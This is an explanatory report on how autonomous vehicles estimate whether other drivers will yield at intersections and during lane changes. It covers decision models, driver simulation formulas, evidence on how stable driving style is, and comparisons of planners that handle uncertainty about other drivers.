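# Inferring Other Drivers' Willingness to Yield: Hidden Driver Traits in Autonomous Driving at Intersections

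## Turning across traffic when the other driver's choice is unknown

An autonomous vehicle that turns or merges across moving traffic has to judge whether approaching drivers will let it in. For example, a car waiting at the foot of a T-intersection with no traffic signal or stop sign may need to cross the near lane and join the far one. Two cars approach in the far lane at the same speed, with similar gaps in front of them. One driver will ignore the waiting car, while the other will brake to make room. The waiting car will collide with the first driver's car if it pulls out in front of it, but if it never pulls out in front of the second, it may have to wait until the traffic ends.

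Ma, Li and colleagues (2020) built this scene in a simulator for *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving with Latent State Inference and Spatial-Temporal Relationships*, and later studies reused it. The waiting car is the ego vehicle, the autonomous vehicle whose decisions are under study, and the intersection is uncontrolled. Traffic keeps to the left, so the ego vehicle turns right, which is equivalent to a left turn in a country that drives on the right.

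About half of the vehicles in police-reported US crashes in 2023 (5.46 million of 10.9 million) were in intersection or intersection-related crashes, according to *Traffic Safety Facts 2023*, published in August 2025 by NHTSA, the federal road safety agency. Intersections account for a smaller share of deaths. *About Intersection Safety*, a Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) page, attributes 12,036 of 42,514 traffic deaths in 2022 to intersections, including driveways. Both figures cover all kinds of intersections, including those with signals. Intersections with no signs or signals are typically on quiet rural or residential roads, according to FHWA. Drivers also have to judge whether others will yield where only the side road has a stop sign, the setting of *Interactive Autonomous Navigation with Internal State Inference and Interactivity Estimation* (Li, Isele and colleagues, 2023).

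Position and speed alone do not reveal whether a driver will yield, because conservative and aggressive drivers behave almost identically until the ego vehicle is in their way. Ma and colleagues made each simulated driver conservative or aggressive with equal probability. This trait is a lasting disposition, distinct from the intention to yield in a particular encounter. Until the ego vehicle arrives, both kinds of driver follow the car ahead, so forecasts of their next few seconds are much the same.

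The simulator contains a faint cue to a driver's trait. A driver who notices the ego vehicle moves closer to the car in front to keep the ego vehicle out. Conservative drivers shrink the gap to between 0.5 and 0.8 of its original size and aggressive drivers to between 0.4 and 0.7, with every value in each range equally likely. For both kinds of driver, two thirds of the values fall in the overlap between 0.5 and 0.7, where a single reading does not change the odds of either trait. Ma and colleagues chose the overlap to imitate the subtlety of real cues. They also point out that a driver's earlier interactions with other cars can reveal the trait when current behavior does not.

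### Time-to-collision rules

Time-to-collision rules are a long-established way to decide when to go, and they do not model the other drivers. For each approaching car, the rule divides the car's distance from the point where the paths cross by its current speed. This gives the time until the car arrives, assuming constant speed. If all these times exceed a fixed threshold, the ego vehicle goes. Otherwise it waits and repeats the calculation.

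Suppose the threshold is 5 seconds. A car 60 metres away at 20 metres per second would arrive in 3 seconds if it held its speed, so the ego vehicle waits, even if the driver has seen it and is about to slow down. A car 110 metres away at the same speed would arrive in 5.5 seconds, so the ego vehicle goes, even if that driver is accelerating. Engineers can raise the threshold to make unsafe turns less common, but the ego vehicle will then wait more often for drivers who are about to yield.

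Isele, Rahimi and colleagues (2017), in *Navigating Occluded Intersections with Autonomous Vehicles using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested the rule in 10,000 simulated trials in each of five layouts. For each layout, they set the threshold to the lowest value that produced no collisions. The ego vehicle got through safely and in time in more than 99% of trials in the four simpler layouts, but in only 39.2% in the fifth, a six-lane road with much denser traffic. All the other trials there timed out at the 20-second limit. In that same layout, a policy that chose its actions at random completed 29.9% of trials, and a neural network trained for the task completed 98.46% but collided in 0.84%.

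Only part of that gap has to do with judging what other drivers will do. Isele and colleagues found that the rule kept the ego vehicle waiting until the road was completely clear, partly because a margin wide enough for the far lanes is much too wide for the near ones. The trained network timed its departures so that cars in distant lanes would be gone by the time the ego vehicle reached them. It also accounted for whether oncoming cars had time to brake, which is closer to this report's subject. But the simulated drivers had no distinct willingness to yield for the network to infer, so the experiment is better evidence of how crude timing hurts performance than of how ignorance about drivers does.

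Fixed rules have also proved unsafe. Two entrants collided in the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge, a US government competition for driverless cars. Isele and colleagues cite a failure to anticipate the other vehicle's intent as one reason.

### The turn as a decision with hidden information

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) models step-by-step decisions in which part of the situation is hidden. Ma and colleagues specify their T-intersection as follows.

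- The state is the position and velocity of every car, together with the trait of every other driver.
- The action is a target speed for the ego vehicle: 0, 0.5 or 3 metres per second, which amounts to wait, creep or go. The path of the turn is fixed.
- The observation is the position and velocity of every car, with a little random error. It leaves out the traits.
- The transition is the rule that produces the next state, a tenth of a second later, from the present state and action. It includes the other drivers' reactions, so it depends on their traits.
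- The reward is +2 for a finished turn and −2 for a collision, plus at most 0.01 per step for moving quickly. After 200 steps, or 20 seconds, the episode ends, and a car still waiting gets neither the bonus nor the penalty.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The ego vehicle would not need earlier observations if it had the full state, but it can't observe the other drivers' traits, so those observations are worth keeping.

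The reward determines how much risk is worth taking. If pulling out succeeds with probability *p*, then, ignoring the small term for speed, going is worth 2*p* − 2(1 − *p*). Waiting until the end is worth nothing, so going is better when *p* exceeds one half. If the other driver is equally likely to brake or drive on, the two choices are worth the same, and even weak evidence about the driver is enough to decide between them (a later section measures the value of such evidence). Isele and colleagues used +1 for success, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for each step. By the same rough arithmetic, their ego vehicle needs a better than four in five chance of success before going beats waiting until time runs out. Differences in collision rates between studies may therefore reflect the designers' choice of penalties as much as skill in judging drivers.

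What the ego vehicle can keep in place of the hidden traits is a belief: the probabilities it assigns to the possible internal states, given everything observed so far. Bayes' rule updates it. For each possible trait *z*, multiply the old probability by the chance of the new observation *o* if *z* were true, then rescale so that the results add up to one:

$$b_{\text{new}}(z) \propto P(o \mid z)\, b_{\text{old}}(z)$$

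In the T-intersection, suppose the other driver is equally likely to be conservative or aggressive and there is no sensor error. If the driver closes the gap to 0.75 of its original size, the probability that the driver is conservative rises to 1, because no aggressive driver leaves that much room. That probability falls to 0 if the gap closes to 0.45, and the odds stay even if it closes to 0.6.

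The decision problem is then to find the rule for turning observations and estimates into actions, called a policy, that gives the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards discounted a little. Only small problems can be solved exactly, so researchers approximate. In *Assistive Decision-Making for Right of Way Navigation at Uncontrolled Intersections*, Tiwari, Vazhaeparampil and Preston (2025) compared three approximate planners that maintain a belief against a planner that applies fixed right-of-way rules. In 60 simulated scenarios, about a third of them deliberately hostile, the fixed rules avoided a collision 61.7% of the time and the three belief-based planners between 93% and 99%.

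The source of the advantage is less clear. In the results table, all four planners predict other drivers' intentions with nearly the same accuracy, between 84% and 86%, which would mean that the gain came from acting sensibly when those intentions were uncertain. In the accompanying text, however, the fixed-rule planner's accuracy is below 60%. Given this discrepancy and the small number of scenarios, the result supports the general approach but little more.

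### Learning a policy by trial and error

Reinforcement learning is another way to approximate a good policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a process in which a system improves through trial and error, guided by the reward. This differs from imitation learning, where the system copies the actions of expert drivers.

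The policy is usually a neural network. It takes inputs such as the positions and speeds of nearby cars and, at the T-intersection, outputs three probabilities, one for each target speed. At first its choices are close to random. The simulator runs many episodes, and the training algorithm adds up the rewards that followed each action. It then adjusts the network's weights so that actions with better results than expected become more likely. Most of the intersection studies use proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how much the policy can change in one update to keep training stable.

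Training a policy takes a lot of driving. Ma and colleagues trained each policy for ten million steps of a tenth of a second, or more than eleven days of continuous driving. Policies collide often during training, so researchers train them in simulators. Isele and colleagues had an autonomous car but still trained only in simulation for safety reasons.

An ordinary network given a single snapshot has no access to the past, where most of the evidence about a driver lies. A recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a summary forward. At each step it combines the newest observation *o* with the previous summary *h*:

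$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, o_t)$$

Training the function *f* determines what the summary retains. If the way a driver closed a gap five seconds ago helps predict what that driver will do now, training can make the summary keep some of that information. The two common recurrent designs are the long short-term memory (LSTM), which Ma and colleagues and Li and colleagues use, and the simpler gated recurrent unit (GRU), which *Learning to Navigate Intersections with Unsupervised Driver Trait Inference* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2021) uses. Across the studies, recurrent networks serve as the policy itself or as a separate estimator of traits.

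### How simulators create aggressive and conservative drivers

The other cars in these simulators follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula for the acceleration of a car behind another car. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, introduced it to reproduce traffic jams on German freeways, with a single lane and no junctions. The acceleration is

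$$\frac{dv}{dt} = a_{\max}\left[1 - \left(\frac{v}{v^*}\right)^{\delta} - \left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^{2}\right], \qquad s^* = s_0 + Tv + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{a_{\max}\, b_{\text{comf}}}}$$

On an empty road, the last term in the bracket is zero, and the car accelerates until its speed *v* reaches the desired speed *v\**. When there is a car ahead, the last term compares the desired gap, *s\**, with the actual gap, *s*. If the actual gap is too small, the bracket becomes negative and the car brakes. The desired gap consists of a minimum distance, an allowance that grows with speed, and an allowance for closing in on the car ahead. The values below come from the intersection simulator of Li and colleagues.

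| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *v\** | desired speed | about 8.4 to 9.0 m/s |
| *s*₀ | minimum distance to the car ahead | 4.5 to 9.0 m |
| *T* | safety time gap | 1.5 s |
| *a*max | maximum acceleration | 3.0 m/s² |
| *b*comf | comfortable braking | 2.0 m/s² |
| Δ*v* | speed of approach to the car ahead | varies |
| δ | how sharply acceleration fades near the desired speed | usually 4 |

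Researchers make a driver aggressive by raising the desired speed, shrinking the gap, or both. The size of these changes determines how hard the traits are to detect.

| Simulator | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | gap 0.5–0.8 of original, 3 m/s | gap 0.4–0.7 of original, 3 m/s |
| Liu and colleagues | gap 0.5–0.7 m, 2.4 m/s | gap 0.3–0.5 m, 3 m/s |
| Li and colleagues, most extreme groups | minimum gap 6.0–9.0 m, about 8.4 m/s | minimum gap 4.5–7.5 m, about 9.0 m/s |

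The drivers in Liu and colleagues' simulator differ in speed as well as in gap, and their gap ranges barely touch. They are much easier to tell apart than the drivers in Ma and colleagues' simulator, although the road is the same, so an estimator's accuracy in one simulator does not indicate its accuracy in the other. In Li and colleagues' simulator, if a typical driver from each extreme group follows a car at 8 metres per second, with both cars at the same speed, the formula gives desired gaps of 19.5 and 18 metres, a difference of only 1.5 metres.

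The formula does not include yielding, so researchers have to add it. Li and colleagues place an imaginary stationary car at the point where the paths cross, and the yielding driver brakes for it according to the same formula. Thirty metres from that point, on an otherwise empty road, a typical conservative driver at 8 metres per second would accelerate by about 0.5 m/s² without the imaginary car and brake at about 3 m/s² with it. Ma and colleagues instead make conservative drivers yield if the ego vehicle is already across their path, or if it approaches the centre of their lane faster than 0.5 metres per second. The ego vehicle creeps at exactly that speed, so creeping towards the lane does not meet the second condition.

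## What is hidden in a driver: trait, intention and future path

In Ma and colleagues' simulator, a driver's trait alone determines whether they yield to an ego vehicle that pushes in. Li and colleagues added an intention that depends only partly on the trait, to imitate the randomness of human decisions. Each driver in their simulator is equally likely to be conservative or aggressive, and conservative drivers intend to yield 90% of the time, compared with 10% for aggressive drivers.

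### Definitions

*A Taxonomy and Review of Algorithms* (Brown, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2020) sorts 200 published models of driver behaviour by what each one estimates. It gives every driver a physical state, such as position and speed, and an internal state, which nobody else can observe. The internal state includes the driver's goals, behavioural traits and mental model of the surroundings. An intention is what the driver is trying to do in the immediate future, while a trait affects how the driver does it. A predicted trajectory covers only future physical states.

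| | What it describes | How long it lasts | Form in Li and colleagues' simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trait | how the driver tends to drive | many encounters | conservative or aggressive |
| Intention | what the driver means to do now | one encounter | yield or not yield |
| Predicted trajectory | where the car will be | until the forecast ends | a list of future positions |

A trait can be modelled as a setting in a control rule, such as the desired speed in the IDM, or as a weight in a reward function that the driver is assumed to maximise. Social value orientation, covered later, is of the second kind. Brown and colleagues also count fatigue and distraction as traits, so their traits need not be lasting. They concede that a reward function can cover intentions as well. For example, a driver who values saving time highly and other people's convenience little will refuse to yield in most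 encounters, so the refusal does not have to be modelled as a separate decision.

Their taxonomy lists "whether or not to yield" among the intentions. Willingness to yield lies between trait and intention. It is the probability that a particular driver, in a particular situation, will form the intention to yield. The driver's trait, the driver's hurry and the traffic behind can all raise or lower that probability.

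### From trait to intention

If the ego vehicle believes with probability *p* that a driver in Li and colleagues' simulator is conservative, the chance that the driver means to yield is

$$P(\text{yield}) = 0.9\,p + 0.1\,(1 - p)$$

At *p* = 0.8, the chance that the driver will yield is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Certainty that the driver is conservative would raise it only to 0.9, so an ego vehicle that knew every driver's trait and nothing else would still be wrong about one intention in ten. A chance of 0.74 is well above the 0.5 threshold for equal reward and penalty, which Li and colleagues also use, but below the 0.8 that Isele and colleagues' harsher penalty requires. To reach 0.8, the ego vehicle would have to be 87.5% sure that the driver was conservative.

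The ego vehicle can also infer a driver's trait from what the driver does. If it is 80% sure that a driver is conservative and then sees the driver yield to another car, Bayes' rule raises that probability to 97%. If the driver refuses to yield, it falls to 31%. A single act is this informative only because the two yielding rates are so far apart. With rates of 0.6 and 0.4, a refusal would lower the probability from 80% to just 73%. The designers chose the rates of 0.9 and 0.1 rather than measuring them from real drivers (a later section covers cooperation in recorded left turns).

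The simulator also makes intentions easier to detect than they may be on a road, because it fixes them at the start of the episode and lets them affect ordinary driving. Among conservative drivers, those who will not yield have a target speed about 0.2 metres per second higher than those who will, and their minimum distance from the car ahead is on average 0.3 metres shorter. These slight differences exist before the ego vehicle does anything. A human driver may decide only when the ego vehicle starts to pull out, in which case there is no earlier cue.

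### Hard cases

An aggressive driver may stop for someone other than the ego vehicle. In a test run that Li and colleagues describe, the ego vehicle turns left while two aggressive drivers wait for pedestrians on a crosswalk. The drivers' trait alone would have been a reason for the ego vehicle to wait, but it can turn safely because the pedestrians block the drivers' path. An intention to yield therefore has to specify whom the driver is yielding to. These drivers are yielding to the pedestrians, so the opportunity to turn ends when the crosswalk clears.

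A courteous driver who has not seen the ego vehicle has no intention towards it and will carry on as an aggressive driver would. The labels "conservative" and "aggressive" leave out whether the driver's mental model of the surroundings includes the ego vehicle. An estimator with only those two labels will treat the lack of braking as evidence of aggression. The ego vehicle is still right to wait, but the estimator has misjudged the driver, who may brake hard on noticing the ego vehicle.

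Drivers also slow down for reasons unrelated to the ego vehicle, such as looking for an address or preparing to turn off. Human drivers treat slowing as an ambiguous signal. *Narrow Passage Interactions* (Youssef, Plant and Waterson, 2023) surveyed 243 UK drivers about meeting an oncoming car where the road is wide enough for only one. Only 48% took slowing without stopping as a sign that the other driver was giving way, compared with 81% for stopping and 93% for flashing headlights. Some respondents took a lack of eye contact as a sign that the other driver would not give way, either because that driver had decided to go first or because the driver had not seen them. The survey relied on a questionnaire and covered narrow passages rather than intersections, but an estimator that treats every drop in speed as yielding would be making an inference that most respondents did not.

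Two drivers may follow identical paths until the ego vehicle moves, then respond differently. One argument for estimating traits instead of predicting paths is based on this case.

### Whether a trait can tell more than a predicted path

Ma and colleagues argue that a driver's internal state is usually as informative as a predicted trajectory, and sometimes more so. When two drivers' predicted paths still look alike, their earlier interactions with other cars may already have revealed their traits. Ma and colleagues also argue that a two-valued label is easier to learn, and easier for a policy to use, than a series of positions.

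The objection is that a good enough path predictor already contains the trait. Let *o* be everything observed so far, *a* the ego vehicle's planned action and *z* the other driver's trait. Then

$$P(\text{path} \mid o, a) = \sum_z P(\text{path} \mid z, o, a)\,P(z \mid o)$$

The right-hand side weights the path predicted for each trait by the probability of that trait. A predictor that gets the left-hand side right has therefore used all the relevant evidence about the trait, whether or not it has an explicit variable for it. Brown and colleagues similarly describe the uninterpretable parameters of a neural network as an implicit representation of driver traits.

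Ma and colleagues' argument holds against forecasts that ignore the ego vehicle's options, while the objection holds for forecasts that take them into account. If *a* is "keep waiting", both drivers carry on and their paths match. If *a* is "pull out now", one driver brakes and the other collides with the ego vehicle.

The predictor also has to allow for more than one future. Li and colleagues forecast a single path with a fixed spread around it. Suppose a car is travelling at 8 metres per second and its driver is 74% likely to yield. In three seconds, it will cover 24 metres if it carries on, or stop after about 11 metres if it brakes at 3 m/s². The single forecast with the smallest expected squared error is about 14 metres, but the car will almost certainly not be there. A predictor can avoid this problem by giving the probability of yielding, or by giving two paths with a probability for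 each.

Li and colleagues' experiments give each side some support. Their network inferred traits and intentions better when it was also trained to predict paths, which fits the objection, since the same cues serve both tasks. But inferring internal states also improved a policy that already had path forecasts. That comparison does not settle the matter, because the forecasts could represent only one future and the network that inferred internal states was trained on the simulator's true labels. The objection is right in principle, but a separate estimate of the trait is useful in practice as long as path predictors fall short of the ideal.

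### Whether driving style is stable

Inferring a trait from earlier behaviour makes sense only if the trait stays the same for long enough. Liu and colleagues treat traits as persistent, unlike manoeuvres such as braking and turning, and assume that a driver's style does not change during an episode. This is a modest assumption for an encounter lasting seconds, but a stronger one if a few seconds of car-following are used to predict how the driver will respond to a car trying to pull out.

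People differ consistently when researchers observe them for long enough. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps*, put 63 people in a driving simulator for up to four motorway drives of about eight minutes each. After allowing for the experimental conditions, they found that 62% of the variation in a drive's average time gap to the car ahead was between people, and the rest was between drives by the same person.

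Short observations gave a much weaker signal. Chen and colleagues also fitted the IDM to 487 stretches of close following, most of them behind cars and some behind trucks, each at least 15 seconds long. Only 16% of the remaining variation in the desired time gap was between drivers, while 55% was between stretches within a single drive. Some of the variation within drives is estimation error. The share between drivers ranged from 9% to 37% depending on how the researchers fitted the model, and was highest when they kept only stretches of 30 seconds or more. Whether the variation within a drive comes from estimation error or from the driver hardly matters for an ego vehicle, because both make a brief observation unreliable.

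Recordings of real traffic show the same dependence on time. *Challenges of Data-Driven Simulation of Diverse and Consistent Human Driving Behaviors* (2024) uses NGSIM, a set of vehicle trajectories recorded on US roads. The researchers split each trajectory in half and fitted the IDM to both parts. Halves from the same driver resembled each other more than trajectories from different drivers did, but the effect disappeared in short trajectories. On motorways in Beijing, a method in *Driver Identification through Stochastic Multi-State Car-Following Modeling* (2020) correctly identified which of eight drivers was at the wheel 82.3% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. It needed ten 15-second samples, a total of two and a half minutes. A car waiting at a junction can rarely observe each approaching driver for that long.

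Many drivers move between driving-style categories over a day. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *The Analysis of Classification and Spatiotemporal Distribution Characteristics*, grouped ride-hailing drivers in Chengdu, China, as aggressive, normal or cautious according to their speed, acceleration and braking. They grouped drivers separately for rush hour, quieter daytime hours and night, so that each driver was compared with others in similar traffic. Of the 3,130 drivers recorded in all three periods, 31.79% stayed in the same group and 3.93% switched between aggressive and cautious. The 31.79% figure probably understates how stable driving style is, because a driver near the boundary between two groups can change group while driving almost the same way. The data also cover only one day.

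Smaller simulator studies found that some drivers changed style within a session. In *Driving Style Recognition Based on Electroencephalography Data From a Simulated Driving Experiment*, 13 participants kept one style throughout and 10 changed style, though only two of those 10 switched between aggressive and conservative. Most of the 17 drivers in *Identification of dynamic driving styles based on behavioral primitives* were cautious at the start and end of a trip and less cautious in the middle.

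All of this evidence concerns speed, acceleration, steering and following distance. Of these researchers, only Youssef and colleagues asked about giving way, and in their survey the situation mattered at least as much as the person. Among the 160 respondents who also completed a driving-style questionnaire, those with a more careful style were more likely to say they would give way on a relaxed drive, but the correlation was only 0.36. When respondents imagined being in a rush, the median answer in the whole sample dropped from "very likely" to "unlikely". The correlation with careful style fell to 0.10, too small to distinguish from zero, while the correlation with an angry style strengthened from −0.19 to −0.35. Being in a rush therefore seems to change which traits matter as well as making people less willing to give way. Respondents also said they would be less likely to give way to an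 autonomous vehicle than to an ordinary family car.

An ego vehicle is therefore better off estimating how a driver is behaving now than what kind of person the driver is, and it must be able to revise that estimate. Brown and colleagues warn that estimators that keep updating a running belief can be slow to discount old evidence. Suppose ten observations in a row each favour "conservative" by two to one. Starting from even odds, the belief reaches 1,024 to 1. If the driver then becomes impatient, it takes ten equally strong observations in the other direction to return to even odds. An estimator that uses only the last few seconds adapts faster, but it is more sensitive to noise and discards the longer record that reveals stable differences between drivers.

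## What knowing the driver's trait is worth to the decision

Knowing that a driver is conservative helps the ego vehicle only if it changes what the vehicle does. A small decision problem shows how much this knowledge can be worth. In this problem, half of drivers yield. Turning is worth +2 if the approaching driver yields and −2 if not, the rewards that Ma and colleagues use for a finished turn and a collision. This is a simplification because it treats every refusal to yield as a crash. Waiting is worth 0.5 because another chance to turn may come.

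Without information about the driver, turning is worth 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 0, so the car waits and gets 0.5. A car that always knew whether the driver would yield would turn in front of the half who do and wait for the rest, averaging 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25. Perfect information is therefore worth 1.25 − 0.5 = 0.75 per encounter.

A trait classifier that Liu and colleagues trained in their simulator was right 96% of the time in testing. An estimate that accurate gives most of the benefit of knowing the trait for certain. When the estimate is "will yield", turning is worth 0.96 × 2 − 0.04 × 2 = 1.84. When it is "will not yield", the car waits and gets 0.5. Each estimate occurs half the time, so the average is 1.17. Much less accurate estimates also help if they are right more than 62.5% of the time. Below that, the car would do better to wait even when the estimate is "will yield", so the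 estimate would be worth nothing.

### Raising the cost of a crash

With these payoffs, a crash loses only as much as a finished turn gains, which nobody would accept on a real road. If a crash costs *C* and the driver yields with probability *p*, turning beats waiting when

$$2p - C(1-p) > 0.5, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{C + 0.5}{C + 2}$$

At a crash cost of 200, the car should go only if it is more than about 99.3% certain that the driver will yield. The 96% estimate is too low, since turning would have an expected value of 0.96 × 2 − 0.04 × 200 = −6.08. The car therefore waits whatever the estimate is, and gets the same 0.5 as before. The estimate has no value once the crash cost exceeds 35.5.

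The table compares this estimate with other kinds of information.

| What the car knows | Average payoff, crash costs 2 | Average payoff, crash costs 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about this driver | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| An estimate of yielding, 96% accurate | 1.17 | 0.50 |
| The driver's trait, for certain, if 90% of conservative and 10% of aggressive drivers yield | 1.05 | 0.50 |
| One exact reading of how far the driver closes the gap, in Ma and colleagues' simulator | 0.75 | 0.75 |
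| Whether the driver will yield, for certain | 1.25 | 1.25 |

The third row uses the yielding rates from Li and colleagues' simulator, where one in ten conservative drivers refuses to yield. That rate is far too high when the penalty for a crash is 200.

The gap reading in the fourth row would classify only two thirds of drivers correctly, but it keeps its value however heavily crashes are penalized. Only conservative drivers leave more than 0.7 of the original gap, and in that simulator they all yield. One driver in six gives such a reading, and the car turns in front of those drivers and waits for everyone else. When crashes are heavily penalized, an estimator's worth depends on whether it can identify some drivers with near certainty and whether its stated probabilities are right at that extreme, so its overall accuracy is a poor guide.

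The results change again if the car can abandon the turn. Suppose it starts to turn, detects that the driver is not braking, and stops short 99 times out of 100. If an abandoned turn is worth 0, a refusal loses 0.01 × 200 = 2 on average, so the figures in the middle column apply again and the figure for the 96% estimate returns to 1.17. If stopping short never failed, the car could attempt the turn with every driver and average 1.0 without any information, and the estimate would raise that to only 1.21. Information about drivers therefore adds most when a failed attempt carries a moderate penalty.

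In the simulators used by Ma and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, the ego vehicle brakes automatically when it gets too close to another car, so a driver's refusal to yield does not always lead to a crash.

### Three lane changes on a freeway

The small problem has one driver and one decision. In *The Value of Inferring the Internal State of Traffic Participants*, Sunberg, Ho and Kochenderfer (2017) measured the value of knowing drivers' traits over a longer task. They simulated a car crossing a four-lane freeway from the rightmost lane to the leftmost, and compared an oracle planner, which was given every driver's hidden parameters, with one that assumed all drivers were the same. When both were allowed an average of 0.5 hard brakes per crossing, the oracle reached the left lane 9 seconds sooner, taking 50% less time. When both had to get there in 10 seconds on average, the oracle caused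 0.40 fewer hard brakes per crossing, also a 50% reduction.

That is the most an estimate could gain over the simple assumption. An extended version, *Improving Automated Driving through Planning with Human Internal States* (Sunberg and Kochenderfer, 2020), examined how much of that gain different planners can obtain. The ego vehicle must now complete its three lane changes within 1,000 metres, or about half a minute at the typical driver's desired speed. It can measure the position and speed of every nearby car exactly.

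Eight hidden parameters determine how each of the other drivers behaves. Five belong to the IDM. For example, the desired speed ranges from 27.8 metres per second for the most timid driver to 38.9 for the most aggressive, and the desired time gap from 2 seconds to 1. The other three belong to MOBIL, a rule for when to change lanes. A MOBIL driver calculates how much a lane change would increase their own acceleration, then adds the change in acceleration for the cars behind, multiplied by a politeness factor. If the total exceeds a threshold and the new follower would not have to brake too hard, the driver changes lanes. Politeness is 1 for the most timid driver and 0 for the most aggressive.

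Crashes cannot occur in this simulation because the other drivers always brake in time and the ego vehicle discards any action that could lead to a crash. Sunberg and Kochenderfer argue that a real vehicle would have a separate crash-prevention system, and they found no suitable model of how people drive in the moments before a crash. Instead of counting crashes, they count an episode as unsafe if any vehicle, including a human-driven one, brakes harder than 4 m/s² or drops below 15 metres per second. Their safety results therefore measure hard braking and slow driving, and it is an assumption that they also apply to crashes.

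The reward is 1 for reaching the left lane in time, minus a penalty whenever something unsafe happens. Sunberg and Kochenderfer tried five penalties, from 0.5 to 8, and ran 5,000 simulations for each planner at each penalty. This gave each planner a curve of success rate against unsafe episodes. A planner whose curve is better throughout is the better planner, regardless of how heavily a reader would penalize a hard brake.

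### Five ways to plan around unknown drivers

All five planners use Monte Carlo tree search. Each planner simulates many possible sequences of actions and responses from the current situation, running more simulations of the actions that have turned out well so far. The car takes the best first action, and the search starts again 0.75 seconds later. The planners differ in what they assume about the other drivers.

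| Planner | Assumption about other drivers | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Assume normal | Everyone has the same middling parameters | Overconfident |
| Naive | Each driver's parameters change at random at every step | Overcautious |
| Mean state | Each driver has exactly the average of the values the planner now believes possible | Overconfident |
| QMDP | Parameters are uncertain now but will be known after the next step | Too optimistic about what it will learn |
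| POMCPOW | Parameters are uncertain, and later observations will gradually narrow them down | Hardest to compute |

The first two do not infer anything about individual drivers. The other three maintain a belief about each driver with a particle filter, which the next section covers. POMCPOW (partially observable Monte Carlo planning with observation widening) comes closest to solving the full POMDP.

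Compared with the two planners that do not infer traits, POMCPOW typically either halved the rate of unsafe episodes or raised the success rate by 50%, with more of one benefit meaning less of the other. The planner that assumed every driver was normal often reached the left lane but caused many unsafe episodes. The mean-state planner usually did better than both planners that do not infer traits, though it too was overconfident.

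The naive planner was safe, but it never reached the left lane in more than 80% of episodes at any of the five penalties. It plans as if it can never learn anything about a driver. Even after ten seconds behind a car that keeps making room for others, it treats that driver as a random draw from the population, so it cannot identify the drivers it could safely move in front of.

Redrawing the parameters at every step can also exaggerate the danger. Suppose one driver in ten would brake hard if the ego vehicle moved in ahead. A real driver's type doesn't change during the manoeuvre, so the risk is 10% however long it takes. A planner that redraws the driver's type at each of five steps calculates a risk of 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. It therefore waits for a larger gap while using up its 1,000 metres.

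Caution based on a wrong model did not always make the car safer. The assume-normal and mean-state planners sometimes had more unsafe episodes when the penalty for unsafe events was increased. Sunberg and Kochenderfer explain that a more cautious plan keeps the car on the road longer, which allows more time for events that the planner's model fails to predict. Hard brakes per kilometre fell, which fits this explanation.

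The small problem shows QMDP's weakness most clearly. If a crash is worth −2 and the driver is 80% likely to yield, turning now is worth 1.2. If the car will learn nothing by waiting, waiting is worth only 0.5, so the car should turn. But QMDP assumes that the car will know the driver's decision a moment later, and values waiting at 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.7, ignoring the small penalty for delay. The car therefore waits, and if no new evidence arrives, it makes the same choice at the next step.

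For the same reason, QMDP assigns no value to gathering information, such as by edging forward to test a driver. The freeway task does not require such actions, and POMCPOW outperformed QMDP in only some of the tests. The difference between them could be larger at an intersection where drivers reveal their traits only when challenged.

QMDP's advantage is speed. Once the planner has fixed the first action, each sampled future becomes a separate problem with nothing hidden, so a computer can solve many in parallel. *Vec-QMDP* (Jin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) used this to build search trees 227 to 1,073 times faster than a leading serial planner. Its planner needs only milliseconds per decision on nuPlan, a large autonomous driving benchmark.

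It leaves out part of the yielding problem, though, because within each sampled future the other cars follow fixed paths whatever the ego vehicle does. The planner can weigh a future in which a driver slows down against one in which the driver carries on, but it cannot represent a driver who brakes only if the ego vehicle pulls out.

### When a simple estimate is enough

The better planners' gains depended on whether a driver's parameters were correlated. Sunberg and Kochenderfer kept the range of each parameter the same and changed only the correlation between them, which they set to 0, 0.75 or 1.

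When the correlation is 1, a single number, the driver's aggressiveness, determines all eight parameters. For example, a driver whose desired speed is 36.1 metres per second, three quarters of the way from timid to aggressive, must have a desired time gap of 1.25 seconds and a politeness factor of 0.25. When the correlation is 0, a driver with the same desired speed could have any desired time gap and any politeness factor.

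A short observation is enough to estimate a driver's desired speed because, as Sunberg, Ho and Kochenderfer pointed out in the 2017 study, the simulated cars spend most of their time near it. The parameters that determine how a driver will react to the ego vehicle are much harder to estimate from such driving. When all the parameters are correlated, however, they can be inferred from speed. The belief soon narrows to almost a single value, leaving little uncertainty for a more sophisticated planner to handle. In that case, the mean-state planner, QMDP and POMCPOW all came close to the oracle.

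With independent parameters, the belief stays uncertain where it matters most, so a planner that replaces it with its average may be planning for a driver who doesn't exist. QMDP did significantly better than the mean-state planner, and POMCPOW did significantly better than QMDP, but all three fell well short of the oracle. In the 2017 study, an earlier relative of POMCPOW closed about half the gap between the baseline and the oracle when the parameters were independent. A planner that used only the most likely set of values hardly improved on the baseline.

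When a driver's parameters are correlated, estimating them is more useful because a few seconds of ordinary driving reveal how the driver will react. A simple planner with a good estimate then does nearly as well as an elaborate one, which reduces the benefit of elaborate planning.

We do not yet know which case is closer to real drivers. The only evidence so far on yielding in particular is the survey of UK drivers described earlier, in which a careful driving style only weakly predicted willingness to give way. Questionnaire answers differ from model parameters, but the survey's results give little reason to expect that ordinary driving reveals who will yield.

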